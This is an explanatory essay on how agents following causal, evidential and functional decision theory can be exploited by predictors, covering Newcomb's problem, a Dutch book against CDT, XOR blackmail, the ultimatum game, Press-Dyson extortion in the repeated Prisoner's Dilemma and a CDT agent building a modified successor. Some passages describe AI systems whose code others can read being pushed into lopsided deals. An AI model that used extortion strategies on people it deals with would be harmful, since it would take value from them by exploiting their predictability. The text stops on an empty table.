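# How Agents Exploit Each Other's Decision Theories, and How the Speed of Commitment Affects Bargaining

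## The games and the decision theories

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions when the outcome is uncertain. Philosophers have argued over the main theories for half a century, though the theories agree on most everyday choices. They disagree when the outcome depends on another party that can predict the choice, such as a blackmailer picking a victim, a seller who knows a buyer's habits, or a program that can read another program's code. The predictor can then use the agent's rule against the agent. Economists study a related problem in bargaining, where the advantage often goes to whoever commits to a demand first, because the other side must then take the remainder or get nothing.

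Wei Dai, whose essay *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out one of the newer decision theories, writes that any decision theory people come up with might have a flaw that other agents can exploit. The flaw might lie in how well the theory's followers cooperate or negotiate, including how quickly and cleverly they can make the commitments they need. Dai is inclined to work on finding and fixing such flaws before trusting any particular theory with much.

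### Three games

In the ultimatum game a proposer suggests a split of $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing.

In the demand game, each side names a share of the $10 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands total $10 or less, each side gets what it demanded. If they total more, they are incompatible, and if both sides hold to them, the result is an impasse and neither gets anything.

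Chicken is the game of two drivers heading for each other. Each can dare (drive on) or yield (swerve), with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Dare | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other side does. In Chicken, the best response to daring is to yield (1 beats 0), and the best response to yielding is to dare (4 beats 3). If the agent puts probability q on the other side daring, then daring has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q) and yielding has an expected payoff of 3 − 2q, so it should dare only when q is below one half. A driver who wants the other to swerve therefore only has to convince her that he is more likely than not to drive on.

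In the demand game, the best response to a demand for $7 is a demand for $3. Any two demands that add up to exactly $10, such as $5 and $5 or $9 and $1, are best responses to each other. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. The demand game has many of these equilibria, and its rules don't determine which one the players will reach. In the ultimatum game, the responder's best response to any offer above zero is to accept, so a proposer who expects her to do this can offer a cent.

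She could try to avoid this by announcing that she will refuse anything under $5. But if the proposer offers $1 anyway, her choice is between $1 and nothing, and a proposer who expects her to take the $1 has no reason to believe the announcement. A commitment binds an agent to a later action, or imposes a penalty for not taking it, and it is credible when the other side believes that the agent will carry it out. If the responder had signed a contract to forfeit $5 if she accepted a low offer, accepting $1 would lose her $4. She would do better to refuse, so her threat would be credible to anyone who had seen the contract.

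A contract is only one way for a responder to commit to refusing. A proposer who can read her mind or source code has no reason to care whether a contract makes her refuse or she reasons her way to refusing every time. An agent's decision theory can therefore act as a commitment in bargaining, which may help or hurt the agent.

### Newcomb's problem and the three theories

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor guessed what she would do and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed she would take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through a version in which the predictor has been right 99%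 of the time and has already left.

Under each of the rival theories, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act by a probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability the agent uses. Here a is the act, o is an outcome and U(o) is its utility.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the ordinary conditional probability, the chance of the outcome given that the agent does a:

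EDT value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Given that someone takes one box, there is a 99% chance that it is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about:

CDT value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that the agent imagines setting the act to a, recalculates everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. The choice does not affect the contents of the box, so the probability p that the box is full is the same for either choice. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, and she usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor foresaw her choice and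 left out the $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two formulas with an agent who chooses between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we can infer that she probably had a reason; maybe a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. If we instead imagine her hand going to the $1 with nothing else in the world changed, she is $99 poorer. EDT uses the first kind of reasoning and CDT the second. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives similar formal definitions and adds that both expectations come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong, a point that matters once predictors are involved.

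Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories which treat a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also compute. Its best-known member is the functional decision theory (FDT) of Yudkowsky and Soares. Write D for the output of the agent's decision procedure:

FDT value of a = Σ P(o | do(D = a)) × U(o)

The agent imagines the procedure giving a different answer, and lets everything that depends on that answer change with it. A good predictor has in effect run the procedure already, so the prediction changes too. The FDT agent therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box. She doesn't believe that her choice affects the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will give the same answer to the same sum although neither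 affects the other. Dai's theory belongs to the same family and is updateless, so its followers stick to the plan that looked best before certain information arrived, even where that information favours another act.

The usual example for separating EDT from FDT is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because the lesion does not run anyone's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is a poor example, because if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation they act on would vanish. They advise philosophers to drop it and base the case against EDT on other problems.

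The same split appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the other player is an exact copy. Suppose each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players sit in separate rooms and know that they reason alike. A CDT agent defects because her choice won't affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin cooperates, and an LDT agent cooperates because the same procedure determines both choices. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's role.

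LDT, however, requires agents to reason about logical impossibilities without explaining how. If a procedure outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so as a matter of logic, so imagining a different output is like imagining that 2 + 2 = 5. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. He also asks why they need an impossible supposition when the agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses action a. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap. Their formula works only if the agent is given a correct map of what depends on what, and they call constructing such maps perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a form of EDT for learning agents that avoids logical impossibilities by tying the agent's beliefs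 about its own policy to its beliefs about other agents that work like it.

After fifty-seven years of debate, by Neal's count, there is still no consensus on what one ought to do. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sides with CDT. He points out that the predictor needn't be very accurate. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box as soon as the accuracy passes 50.05%, which a predictor could achieve with ordinary statistics about the people who walk in. In that case, he thinks, the money is plainly already there or not, so one should take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the person's thoughts. The person choosing then can't tell whether she is the simulation, so even CDT favours one box. Neal also defends defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as people usually pose it.

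Studying exploitation doesn't require settling which decision theory is correct. Even if CDT is the correct account of rational choice, a predictor can foresee how its followers will behave and act on that prediction.

### What counts as exploitation

One agent exploits another when it uses knowledge of how the other makes decisions to get it to act in a way that benefits the exploiter and harms the exploited agent.

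Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written on commitment races (situations in which each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to), insists that exploitation requires the exploiter to gain. Nobody can exploit a rock, he points out, and nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. Others may still do nasty things to that agent and leave it very unhappy, but this is not exploitation. In Chicken, if both drivers have bound themselves to dare, both get 0, and each has hurt the other without exploiting anyone. If instead one driver commits to daring because he knows that the other always plays her best response, he exploits her, getting 4 while she gets 1, where both could have had 3. The distinction matters when judging defences, because an agent can make itself impossible to exploit and still come out worse than if it had given in.

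The agent's loss has to be measured against a baseline, and this part of the definition is less clear. The driver who ends up with 1 is better off than if she had crashed, and a responder who accepts one cent of the $10 is a cent richer than if she had refused. They have lost only compared with what they would have got if the other side had not been able to count on them to give way. It seems right to call this exploitation, given who gains and how, but it is a weaker charge than saying that an agent paid out money it could have kept.

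Doing worse than the followers of some other theory isn't enough either. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) shows how to construct a case where this happens to any given theory, called XDT. One box visibly holds $1,000. A second, opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 if XDT does not. The agent knows all this and may take only one box. If XDT permits only the visible box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the visible box gets $1,000. If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, so a rule of always taking the visible box does at least as well and sometimes better.

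Yudkowsky and Soares make their claims for FDT only about "fair" problems, roughly those in which the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on which theory led it there. Skalse's game seems fair by this definition, because anyone who takes the opaque box gets the same contents, whichever theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, a game that punishes anyone who does what a copy of the FDT agent does, and they admit that they have no principled way to exclude it. Skalse suggests that followers of different theories may not be facing the same problem at all, since those who know their own theory will have different beliefs about what they are about to do. He notes that some versions of Newcomb's problem would then stop being a fair comparison too. Sjölander complains that authors keep claiming that one theory outperforms another without saying what they are measuring,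 and this complaint applies to much of the literature discussed here.

Exploitation gives a firmer test of a decision theory. A follower of XDT may leave Skalse's game with $1,000, and a CDT agent leaves Newcomb's problem $1,000 richer, so neither has lost anything to anyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give more weight to cases where an agent loses money to someone else although it could have walked away losing nothing. For example, a seller who can predict a CDT buyer gets him to pay for boxes that will probably turn out empty. These cases also matter more in practice, they argue, because a seller who makes a profit on every CDT buyer has a motive to look for them. Newcomb's predictor has no evident motive for handing out millions, and hardly anyone will ever meet it, so a CDT agent might reasonably dismiss that problem.

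## Losing money to someone who predicts you

### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a sale in which a buyer may buy one of two boxes, B1 or B2, for $1, or buy neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she thought he would not buy. Only B2 contains money if she predicted that he would buy B1, and both boxes do if she predicted that he would buy neither. Buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his expected winnings, and he has no coin or other random device whose outcome the seller can't predict.

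If he buys a box, the chance that it contains money is only 0.25, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He paid $1 for it, so on average he loses $0.25 and the seller gains $0.25. He could have avoided this loss by buying nothing. An EDT buyer does so because, given that he buys a particular box, that box is probably empty.

A CDT buyer reasons that his choice can't change what the seller did yesterday. He therefore asks how likely each box is to contain money before he takes his own choice into account. Write p1 for his probability that the seller predicted he would buy B1, p2 for B2, and p0 for neither. A box contains money unless the seller predicted that he would buy that box, so:

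Chance of money in B1 = p0 + p2

Chance of money in B2 = p0 + p1

The two chances add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2, which equals 1 + p0 because p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1. Since this total is at least 1, the two chances can't both be below one half. So whatever the buyer thinks the seller predicted, he gives at least one box a 50% or higher chance of holding $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he is willing to pay $1 for it.

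Once he has paid, he treats his purchase as evidence about the seller's prediction and concludes, as she does, that the box is empty with probability 0.75. He could have worked out beforehand that he would regret buying it.

A supporter of CDT can answer that refusing is the mistake. If the seller expects him to refuse, the refuser walks away from two boxes that are each at least 75% likely to hold $3, when he could have bought one for $1. The same argument supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but here a buyer who acts on it does worse, on average, than if he had ignored the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT".

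### Making the loss certain

The buyer loses money only on average, since one time in four he finds $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

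On Monday, the CDT buyer treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. He knows he will buy a box that will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 is cheaper, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call such a set of offers a Dutch book, because the agent accepts each offer he faces and is then sure to lose. Letting the buyer return the box for a small fee after Tuesday's sale might not work as well, because a buyer who foresaw returning it might not buy it.

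The buyer loses money because of how he would choose on Tuesday. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20. The seller would prefer him to refuse to pay the $0.20, because she makes more from selling him a box.

Supporters of CDT might reply that an agent can reasonably want one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to bind herself to taking one box before the predictor has studied her, but afterwards she takes both. Her supporters say she changes her mind because she can no longer causally influence the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation for Newcomb's problem, and they note that EDT agents change their minds in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. But the buyer loses no causal influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction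 on Sunday. The only difference is that Tuesday's choice has become his present choice, and a CDT agent treats his present choice differently from all his others.

### Can the buyer hold the beliefs the argument needs?

The argument requires only that the buyer's probabilities add up to 1 and that he trusts the seller to have filled the boxes according to her rule. His beliefs needn't be stable, and they probably won't be. If he becomes confident that he will buy B1, he thinks B1 is probably empty and B2 is worth at least $2.25, so he prefers B2. Once he expects to buy B2, the same reasoning makes him prefer B1. If he becomes confident that he will buy nothing, he thinks both boxes are probably full and wants to buy one. Whatever he ends up believing, he values at least one box at $1.50 or more.

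*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes the philosopher James Joyce's procedure for such cases. The agent keeps revising her beliefs about what she will do until the options she is still considering look equally good. With the two boxes, the buyer ends up thinking he is equally likely to take either. Each box then looks worth at least $1.50, so he buys one and loses $0.25 on average, as before.

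Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses the view, held by some philosophers, that a person who is deliberating shouldn't treat her own act as evidence about the past. Accepting this view would stop the buyer from going back and forth, but it wouldn't save him any money. An EDT buyer who accepted it would no longer expect the box he chose to be empty, so he would buy one too.

A more promising reply is that the buyer could use several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. Both purchases then look bad, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better on every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as one way to keep the core of CDT and avoid the loss. But the buyer has to give up the principle that a rational agent should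 always accept one of two complementary bets (roughly, bets where one wins when the other loses), and philosophers disagree about whether that is a problem.

The buyer might also decline because he dislikes risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, examines a closely related case, in which a CDT agent seems bound to take a risky option instead of a safe one, and shows that she has to take it only if she is risk-neutral. A CDT buyer who sees an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1 could likewise refuse the box. But a seller who is right 99% of the time could put $90 in each box she expects him to leave and still make an average of $0.10 per sale. The buyer would then have to turn down what looks to him like at least an even chance of gaining $89, for fear of losing $1.

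### Does randomising help?

If the buyer chose his box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would find $3 at least half the time and make $0.50 or more on average, so the seller would lose money. However, a CDT buyer never strictly prefers to toss the coin. He is willing to toss it only when both boxes look equally good to him, and then choosing alphabetically looks just as good. An extra cent in B1 may be enough to remove the tie.

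A CDT agent won't pay for a coin to make her choice unpredictable either. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can be in Damascus or Aleppo, and you die if you are in the same city as him. He has already chosen his city by predicting yours. His predictions are perfect, except that for $1 you can buy a coin to choose your city, and he can't predict how it will land. You value your life at $1,000. With the coin you have a 50% chance of surviving, and without it you are sure to die. But a CDT agent thinks at least one of the cities has a 50% or higher chance of being safe, so she values going there at $500 or more. She values the coin at only $499 after its price, so she doesn't buy it, and she dies.

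The seller of the boxes can also punish randomising by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing then causes him to lose, so a CDT buyer chooses a box without tossing, and the seller profits as before. Leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss works less well, because the buyer may suspect that they are empty and keep his money.

### Requiring choices that remain best once made

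Another proposal is to amend CDT so that an agent may choose only what would still look best to her if she knew she was going to choose it. Philosophers call such a choice ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In the adversarial offer, no option is ratifiable, so the amended theory rules out everything the buyer can do. If he knows he will take B1, he would rather have B2; if he knows he will take B2, he would rather have B1; and if he knows he will refuse, he would rather buy.

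If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, tossing it to choose between the two boxes is ratifiable and makes him money. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty when she predicts a toss, a buyer who knows he will toss would rather not buy, and again nothing is ratifiable. A supporter of the amendment could insist that the buyer must also be able to hide whether he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that someone who insists on this might as well say that Newcomb's problem is impossible or irrelevant.

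They also consider a buyer who carries out on Tuesday whatever plan he would have chosen on Monday. He plans to refuse both offers, so he keeps his $0.20. The original sale has no earlier choice at which he could form a plan, so he still buys a box.

### XOR blackmail

An EDT agent refuses the adversarial offer but loses money in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. The letter tells her that he has sent it only because exactly one of two things is true:

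- she has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter
- she has termites, and she will not pay

"XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both". If the predictor never makes a mistake, he sends letters as follows:

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter | No letter |
| Termites | No letter | Letter |

Suppose a homeowner who follows EDT receives the letter. If she pays, she certainly has no termites, so she values paying at −$1,000. If she refuses, she certainly has termites, so she values refusing at −$1,000,000 and therefore pays.

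After reading the letter, a CDT agent assigns some probability t to her house having termites. Paying won't change t, so paying has an expected value of −$1,000,000 × t − $1,000, and refusing has an expected value of −$1,000,000 × t. Refusing is $1,000 better for any value of t, so she refuses, even if she knows herself well enough to infer from the letter that her house has termites.

An LDT agent also refuses. If her decision procedure gave the answer "pay", the predictor would have foreseen it, which might have changed whether he sent the letter but not whether there were termites. Yudkowsky and Soares show how the two agents' reasoning differs by supposing that each has refused, in a house with termites, and asking what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would still have had the letter and the termites and been $1,000 poorer, although this would mean that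 an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The LDT agent answers that she would never have received the letter.

Suppose ten of 1,000 houses have termites. If the owners all follow EDT, the sender writes to the 990 whose houses are sound and collects $990,000. If they are all known to refuse, he writes to the ten with termites and collects nothing. The same ten houses have termites in both cases, so the EDT owners have paid only for good news about their houses. The sender doesn't threaten to damage anything.

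### Can EDT be defended?

A standard defence of EDT appeals to self-knowledge. In the smoking lesion case, an agent who notices her craving for a cigarette already has the evidence that smoking would give her, so she learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking and may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence there but argue that it fails in the letter case. Even if a homeowner understands her motives perfectly and knows that she will pay, refusing will still be correlated with termites because of the rule for sending letters. She escapes only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, since she then can't work out what to expect given that she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares follow Joyce in objecting that EDT can't be the correct theory if someone must first identify the best action and then convince the agent that she will take it.

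Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* considers a better defence. The homeowner has received the letter and knows it is true, so she can deduce that if she refuses to pay, she has termites. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem already treat their choice as bearing on a past prediction. Whether the house has termites is also already settled, so it seems arbitrary for them to ignore how her choice bears on that.

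Barnett answers that in Newcomb's problem the prediction determines whether the money is in the box, while the predictor in the termite case only finds out whether there are termites. He thinks an agent should take into account the effects of being the kind of agent who acts a certain way. Being the kind who pays affects the prediction and the letter, but not the termites. A CDT agent would reject this reasoning in Newcomb's problem, so Barnett is answering EDT as someone who also favours taking one box.

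The disagreement is about whose losses to compare. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, which seems to favour EDT. But the gap arises because the sender writes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. Before anyone knows who has termites, a refuser in the example above expects to lose $10,000 and a payer $10,990. An EDT homeowner would agree with this comparison before any letter arrived, and would choose to bind herself to refusing. This defence of EDT therefore seems weak, because she ends up following a policy that she would earlier have paid to avoid.

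In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with David Lewis that EDT agents irrationally "manage the news", acting to get good news about things they can't affect. They deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since FDT agents also take one box. They consider XOR blackmail better evidence, because FDT agents, unlike EDT agents, refuse to pay. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a series of choices in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. But he doesn't think average winnings show much, since almost any theory does worse than a rival in some case.

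### What the exploiter needs

A CDT buyer always takes one of the two boxes, so a seller who guessed at random would be right half the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who does any better than this can make a profit by adjusting the prize. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in each box she expects him to leave. The buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, so he pays $1 for a box. The box he buys contains on average 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, so she makes about five cents.

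People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the sale to rock-paper-scissors, where most people fall into patterns that an opponent can use. They cite an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect AI systems to face such situations much more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect an AI system's code or model weights.

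XOR blackmail also works with an unreliable predictor. Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites and that the predictor correctly predicts the owner's response 75% of the time. Once she receives the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.3% if she pays and 2.9% if she refuses. An EDT agent values this difference at about $26,000, so she still pays the $1,000. With these figures, she would pay even if the predictor's accuracy were a little over 51%.

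A copy of the victim can take the predictor's place. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends CDT, but it describes a game in which two players each decide whether to open a box. Before deciding, each can pay $65 for a bet that returns $140 if the box contains money. Two CDT players who reason alike both buy the bet and open the box, and each always loses $5.

The letter works on the homeowner only if she believes that the sender is honest and fairly accurate. An EDT agent would ignore it if she thought he sent the same one to everybody. The CDT buyer will buy a box whether or not he knows how accurate the seller is, as long as he trusts her to have filled the boxes by her rule. But if he doesn't know, his loss doesn't count against CDT in particular, because an EDT buyer who thought the seller was guessing would also value a box at $1.50 and buy one. And on Monday, a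 CDT buyer who thought she was guessing would refuse to pay the $0.20, because he would expect a profit on Tuesday.

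## Adapting to demands, and whether an agent can stop doing it

In the adversarial offer, the seller had to predict which box the buyer would choose. A bargainer can often rely on the simpler prediction that the other side will make its best response to whatever demand it faces. She can work out the response to each demand she might make, then choose the demand that gives her the best outcome.

### The $9.99 argument

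In the ultimatum game, this usually helps the proposer, who can offer a cent to a responder who will take anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory, described the opposite case in a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, who thought that a superintelligent AI system could safely follow CDT. In Yudkowsky's example, an LDT responder will refuse any offer below $9.99, and a CDT proposer can foresee this. His offer has no effect on her policy, so he treats the policy as fixed. He offers $9.99 and keeps a cent, because a lower offer would leave him with nothing.

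The responder decides how much to demand by working out what the proposer would offer under each policy she might have. He would offer $5 if she refused anything less than $5, and $8 if she refused anything less than $8. Her best policy therefore leaves him just enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

A CDT responder would need something like a contract to make such a policy credible. The LDT responder doesn't, because the proposer foresaw the result of the same procedure the responder uses to decide whether to take an offer of $5. If that result were "accept", the proposer would have had no reason to offer more.

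An EDT proposer who already knew the responder's policy would give way too. Once he knows the policy, his offer is no longer evidence about it, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is no longer bad news when both are transparent. An agent is exploitable here if it adapts to a demand that it takes as given. An updateless agent might refuse to adapt if it judged in advance that a reputation for giving way would attract such demands.

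Holding out for $9.99 is risky for the responder. Suppose she thinks the proposer will adapt with probability p and otherwise offer $5 whatever she does. Holding out for $9.99 is then worth $9.99 × p, while holding out for $5 gets her $5 either way, so the higher demand is better only if p is above about one half. Yudkowsky used the $9.99 demand to show how much a CDT agent could lose. For bargaining, he himself proposes refusing unfair offers with a set probability.

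### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent can also adapt without thinking about anyone's policy, by doing more of whatever has worked so far. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how to exploit such an agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their strategies let one player "enforce a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards" (quoted in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, 2013).

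The strategies depend only on what happened in the previous round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, Press and Dyson first proved that either player can impose a linear relation between the two players' average scores, just by choosing how likely she is to cooperate after each possible outcome. They called these strategies "zero-determinant", because their proof used determinants. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) gives the definition of the extortionate ones, from which this relation follows:

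her score − P = χ × (his score − P)

P is what each player gets per round when both defect. The extortioner chooses a number χ (chi) greater than 1. If χ = 3, she gains three times as much above P as the other player does.

For example, suppose that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. To impose χ = 3, the extortioner can cooperate with these probabilities:

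- 11/13 after a round in which both cooperated
- 1/2 after a round in which she cooperated and he defected
- 7/26 after a round in which she defected and he cooperated
- 0 after a round in which both defected

To see why this works, let a, b, c and d be the long-run shares of rounds with these four outcomes, in the same order. Over a long game, she must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take one. She stops cooperating with probability 2/13 after the first outcome and 1/2 after the second, and she starts again only after the third, with probability 7/26. So (2/13)a + (1/2)b = (7/26)c. Multiplying by 26 gives 4a + 13b = 7c.

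We can subtract three times the amount by which his score exceeds 1 from the amount by which hers exceeds 1. The result is 2 − 6 = −4 when both cooperate, −1 − 12 = −13 when only she cooperates, 4 + 3 = 7 when only he cooperates, and 0 when both defect. Its long-run average is therefore −4a − 13b + 7c, which is zero by the previous equation. His choices affect how often each outcome occurs, but they can't change this average.

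His average score still depends on how much he cooperates:

| He cooperates | His average score | Her average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) shows that his best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives her more than the 3 points she would get if they both always cooperated. A player who keeps adjusting his behaviour to raise his own score will move down the table, and each improvement he makes raises her score more than his. By choosing a larger χ, she can push him close to his minimum. With χ = 10, the best he can get is 1.31 while she gets 4.13, and with χ = 100 his best is 1.03. He is still slightly better off cooperating than defecting, like the proposer who keeps one cent.

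### When the other player refuses, or the population evolves

Press and Dyson contrasted this self-adjusting player, whom they called evolutionary, with one who has a "theory of mind" and understands that his strategy can influence hers. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains that when a player with a theory of mind faces a committed extortioner, the game becomes an ultimatum game. He can give in by always cooperating, or he can refuse and lower both scores. In the example above, defecting every time lowers his score by 0.91 points a round and hers by 2.73. If she notices that he won't give in, she would do better to offer fairer terms, but if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, he just loses points by refusing.

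Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each enforces a gain above 1 that is three times the other's, both must score 1. A player using tit-for-tat, who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, also ends up in mutual defection with the extortioner in the example. She eventually defects, he copies her, and once both have defected in the same round, neither cooperates again. Tit-for-tat prevents her from getting a larger share, but it doesn't recover the gains from cooperation. It may do better when the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that it is then an efficient defence against extortion.

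In an evolving population, successful strategies spread, so it matters how extortioners do against each other. *The Evolution of Extortion* describes how other strategies can replace a population of constant defectors by chance. An extortioner in such a population is at no disadvantage, because she also ends up defecting and scores 1. But with the payoffs above, a lone cooperator among extortioners scores 1.91 while they score 1 against each other, so cooperators spread. In a population of only extortioners and cooperators, extortioners do better only while they make up less than four ninths of it. *The Art of War* summarises work by Adami and Hintze, who found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution. These strategies can succeed if players recognise each other's type and treat their own kind differently.

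The evidence on people is mixed. In an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so the generous strategies earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) disputes that generosity earns more, and suggests that people in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn. If so, they resisted extortion partly because they had not yet discovered that giving in would earn them more.

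Computer tournaments give no general answer either. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse settings. Extortion works against opponents who adapt and don't punish it, and whether it is worth trying depends on how common they are.

### Would a CDT agent repair itself?

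A CDT agent that understands all this would want to stop adapting, at least in some cases. If it can rewrite its own decision procedure, or build a successor and hand over its resources, it will judge either option by its causal effects, as it judges everything else.

In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent gains an expected $979,000 by binding itself to take one box before the predictor has studied the agent. Binding itself afterwards would only cost the agent $1,000.

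A CDT agent with foresight will therefore build a successor that takes one box if the predictor studied it after the change, and two boxes if the predictor relied on anything earlier. The successor will also cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent who reads its new code and cooperates because of what it reads. But it will defect against a twin copied from the original agent before the change and kept in a distant room, because nothing the original agent does to itself can affect that twin. Yudkowsky and others call this successor "Son-of-CDT". It doesn't follow CDT, because it sometimes leaves $1,000 behind, and it doesn't follow LDT, because it ignores logical connections that the original agent could not causally influence.

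A decision theory is not necessarily flawed just because an agent following it would replace it. Any agent would want to switch theories if it were about to enter a place where the police punished people for following its current one. The problem for CDT is that the replacement is incomplete.

Cohen asked Yudkowsky why a CDT agent couldn't do all this before any dangerous rival appeared, and replace itself with an agent nobody could exploit. Yudkowsky answered that the successor would still lose. In the ultimatum game, the CDT agent foresees that an LDT rival will ignore its attempt to become unexploitable and keep refusing anything under $9.99 from whatever successor it builds. The CDT agent sees no way for its choice of successor to change this, so it builds one that pays the $9.99.

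A table of how much of the $10 the successor keeps makes the disagreement easier to follow. Some rivals adjust their demands to the successor's policy, and others demand $9.99 whatever it is.

| Successor's policy | Against a rival it can influence | Against a rival that demands $9.99 regardless |
|---|---|---|
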